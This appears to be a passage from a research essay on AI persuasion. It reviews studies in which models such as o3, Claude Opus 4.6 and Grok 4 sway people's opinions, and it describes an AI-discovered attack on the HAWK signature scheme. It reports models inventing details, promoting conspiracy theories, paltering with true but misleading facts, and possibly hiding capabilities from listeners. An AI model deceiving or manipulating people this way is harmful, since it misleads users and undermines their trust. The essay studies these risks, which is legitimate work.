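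For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. It runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores (The Hacker News, 2026). At the same speed per step, the old attack would have taken that server about 28,000 years. The new attack still takes exponential time, so it still can't break larger HAWK keys in practice, but keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended.

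Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack and then published it. A speaker who kept such an attack secret could do something that every listener believed impossible, without necessarily revealing this ability in its messages. Azar's certified persuasion would fail if the speaker had a secret attack on the problems it relies on, and a receiver can't rule out such an attack by looking up the best published method.

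Checking a discovery can also take longer than making it. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by choosing a secret key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This attack can't be tested the same way, because running it would require 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. The model found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

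### Choosing two facts out of nine

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* separates the advantage of having more facts from the advantage of understanding the listener. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want.) A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as development speed, safety and public trust, so there are nine facts.

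The persuader knows all nine facts and the target knows five. The target initially prefers proposal C, but would choose B if it knew everything. The persuader wants it to choose A, which it does if it learns only two particular facts. For example, a target may switch from C to A after learning that A speeds up development and C makes AI less safe. The target would then switch to B if it learned that B speeds up development and increases public trust.

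The speaker in the painting example had a tiny version of the same problem, because four missing facts allow only 16 selections. Given what the target wanted and already knew, a simple program could try them all.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It took every fact at face value and answered questions about its knowledge and values, but it never volunteered information. In some games the persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values, and in the others the persuader had to ask about them.

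Guessing rarely works in this game. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. A persuader who picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × (1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The second is the probability that both necessary facts then come up. Their product peaks at 7.5 percent when n = 6.

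In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They received assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had measured with a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Revealed |
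|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, OpenAI's o3 was much better than people at choosing which facts to disclose once it knew what the bot wanted, but it was bad at finding out what the bot wanted. In the hidden condition, where it had to ask, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Against people with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the same condition and still won half the time.

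This version of o3 dates from April 2025, so its poor questioning is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. o3's predecessor, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025).

The results with human targets are also less certain than those with the bot. The 94 percent is 17 games out of 18. The researchers excluded half of the completed games in the second experiment and 60 percent in the third, because the target's first choice didn't match the values they had been given or had reported. Human persuaders trailed o3 by a statistically significant margin only when the target's knowledge and values were revealed.

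### What persuaded the human targets?

The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading the messages that people received. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's messages persuaded people 51 percent of the time but would have persuaded the bot only 2 percent of the time. People's choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19 percent of games they were better, so the gap doesn't show that people reasoned badly. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people may have gone along with the persuader.

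*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* attributes o3's success with people largely to the amount of information it supplied. In the hidden games, o3 disclosed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did. But the number of facts disclosed didn't significantly predict success in a statistical model that also included the type of persuader and the length of the messages, so some other feature of o3's messages may have mattered more.

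One possible explanation is that o3 made things up. Moore, Cooper and colleagues state that persuaders couldn't report false information to the bot, but o3 could write anything to people. The proposals are fictional, with no details beyond the nine facts. But in the published transcripts, o3 told one target that 2 percent of an energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and told another that school dietitians had helped to draft a lunch menu. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so its results with people don't show how well o3 would persuade if it had to be truthful.

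### Does it help to know the listener?

In much larger experiments, knowing about the individual listener made little difference. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some models received personal details, such as the person's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for it. These details increased the average change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

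A model of listeners in general was more useful. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The AI then wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for AI models with openly available weights, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

Better simulated listeners may make such rehearsals more effective. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their beliefs after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers also built a simulated listener that keeps its beliefs in a small Bayesian network. A language model that read the transcripts rated this listener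 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing a listener. This test is easier than predicting what a particular person will believe.

### Many claims, quickly

The most effective instruction in the 2025 political experiments was to supply facts and evidence, which changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than supplying facts. Across instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

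The additional claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A speaker who said only true things might therefore lose little persuasiveness, as long as it could find enough true things to say.

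Skilled people can't produce claims at this rate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they were more persuasive. They changed opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI changed them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

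In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance. The researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 55 words, delivered after about 92 seconds, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by the number of claims, which the limits reduced from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made about five per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12.

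The AI was also better at raising money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect on political opinions mostly faded, however, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

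### Conspiracy theories under a rule of accuracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of truthful but misleading AI. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The AI had to use only accurate and truthful arguments in one experiment and could invent evidence in the other three. The table shows how far people's confidence in the theory moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

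| AI | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Share of false claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and lowered people's confidence by 14 points.

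The accuracy rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two-thirds, while arguing against one worked about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from the 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't support the theory when it was supposed to, which lowered belief. When it did support the theory, it had 64 percent of its usual effect. A fact-checking program rated 91 percent of the theories as false, so accurate claims made in support of them mostly led people away from the truth.

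The AI made some false claims despite the rule, so this isn't a pure test of truthful persuasion. But even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by 5.1 points. In them, the AI emphasised suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Falsehoods don't appear to have been the main source of persuasion for the newer models either, since Claude's share of false claims was half of Grok's and it had at least as much effect.

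These results also show that the average-belief rule isn't enough to protect a listener, because beliefs can average out correctly and still depend heavily on who happened to be speaking. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points in one group and fell by 12.1 in the other, so the average hardly changed, as the rule requires. But a random draw decided which side each person heard, and that draw carried no information about the theory.

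### Computation, attention or trust?

None of these experiments gave people a problem that was too hard to compute. A participant could have looked up most of the AI's claims, given enough time. In the comparison with expert persuaders, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims, which leaves about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each one. The obvious limit here is attention, which a listener could run short of even if every claim were trivial to verify.

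Novelty and trust probably matter too. People rated the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory higher for giving them new information. Those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, although frequent users were harder to persuade. In the political conversations, people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims (0.05).

Researchers could isolate the effect of computation on beliefs by giving two groups the same true facts and as much time as they wanted. One group would also get a checkable calculation of what the facts imply, so any difference in beliefs would come from the calculation. The number game with its long sums comes closer to this design than the AI experiments do.

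The newest models in the political and conspiracy experiments date from the first half of 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, but they may not be much more persuasive. In the 2025 political experiments, ten times as much training computation increased persuasion by about 1.6 points, and larger commercial models weren't reliably more persuasive than smaller ones.

### Would an assistant help?

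A listener can use AI too. The conspiracy experiments offer some indirect evidence that this can help, because everyone who had heard an AI argue for a theory then talked to a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, the second conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

This was an unusually favourable case for an assistant. The researchers told people that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI knew what the first had said and had false claims to refute. When a speaker misleads using only true statements, an assistant has to notice what was left out, which is harder than checking claims.

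Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested AI models on both sides of this problem. In their game, a sender knows several things about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. It pays for each explicit statement, and it pays a penalty if a reliable check contradicts one. The receiver has a limited budget for checks and then estimates every attribute, including those the sender didn't mention. One measure of the receiver's behaviour is its pessimism:

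pessimism = sum over unmentioned attributes of weight × (average value − receiver's estimate)

A receiver scores zero if it ignores the sender's reasons for silence and above zero if it treats silence as bad news. But a suspicious receiver can still misread what the silence means. In an example from the paper, an insurer's AI notices that a claim leaves out the patient's risk factors, wrongly takes the omission as a sign of severe illness, and judges the claim too favourably.

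Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments between five AI models. The best senders were often weak receivers, and vice versa, so persuasiveness is a poor basis for choosing a listener's assistant. Receivers did better against all the senders when their instructions included a short guide based on successful earlier games. Only AIs took part, so the tournaments don't show whether a person would follow an assistant's advice over a fluent speaker's.

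An assistant should help most with the shortage of attention seen in the persuasion experiments. It can look up 37 claims while its user reads the first one. It can also run any published algorithm, so anyone could use the attack on HAWK once Anthropic had released it. An assistant is less likely to help its user find a new attack, because few buyers would spend $100,000 to examine one contract.

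A buyer's assistant can't factor the product of two large primes that the seller chose, even if it is as capable as the seller. A popular assistant may be easier to fool than the buyer, because the seller can buy access to the same model and test drafts until one fools it. No assistant can look up a fact that only the seller knows, so the buyer still has to ask why the seller didn't mention it.
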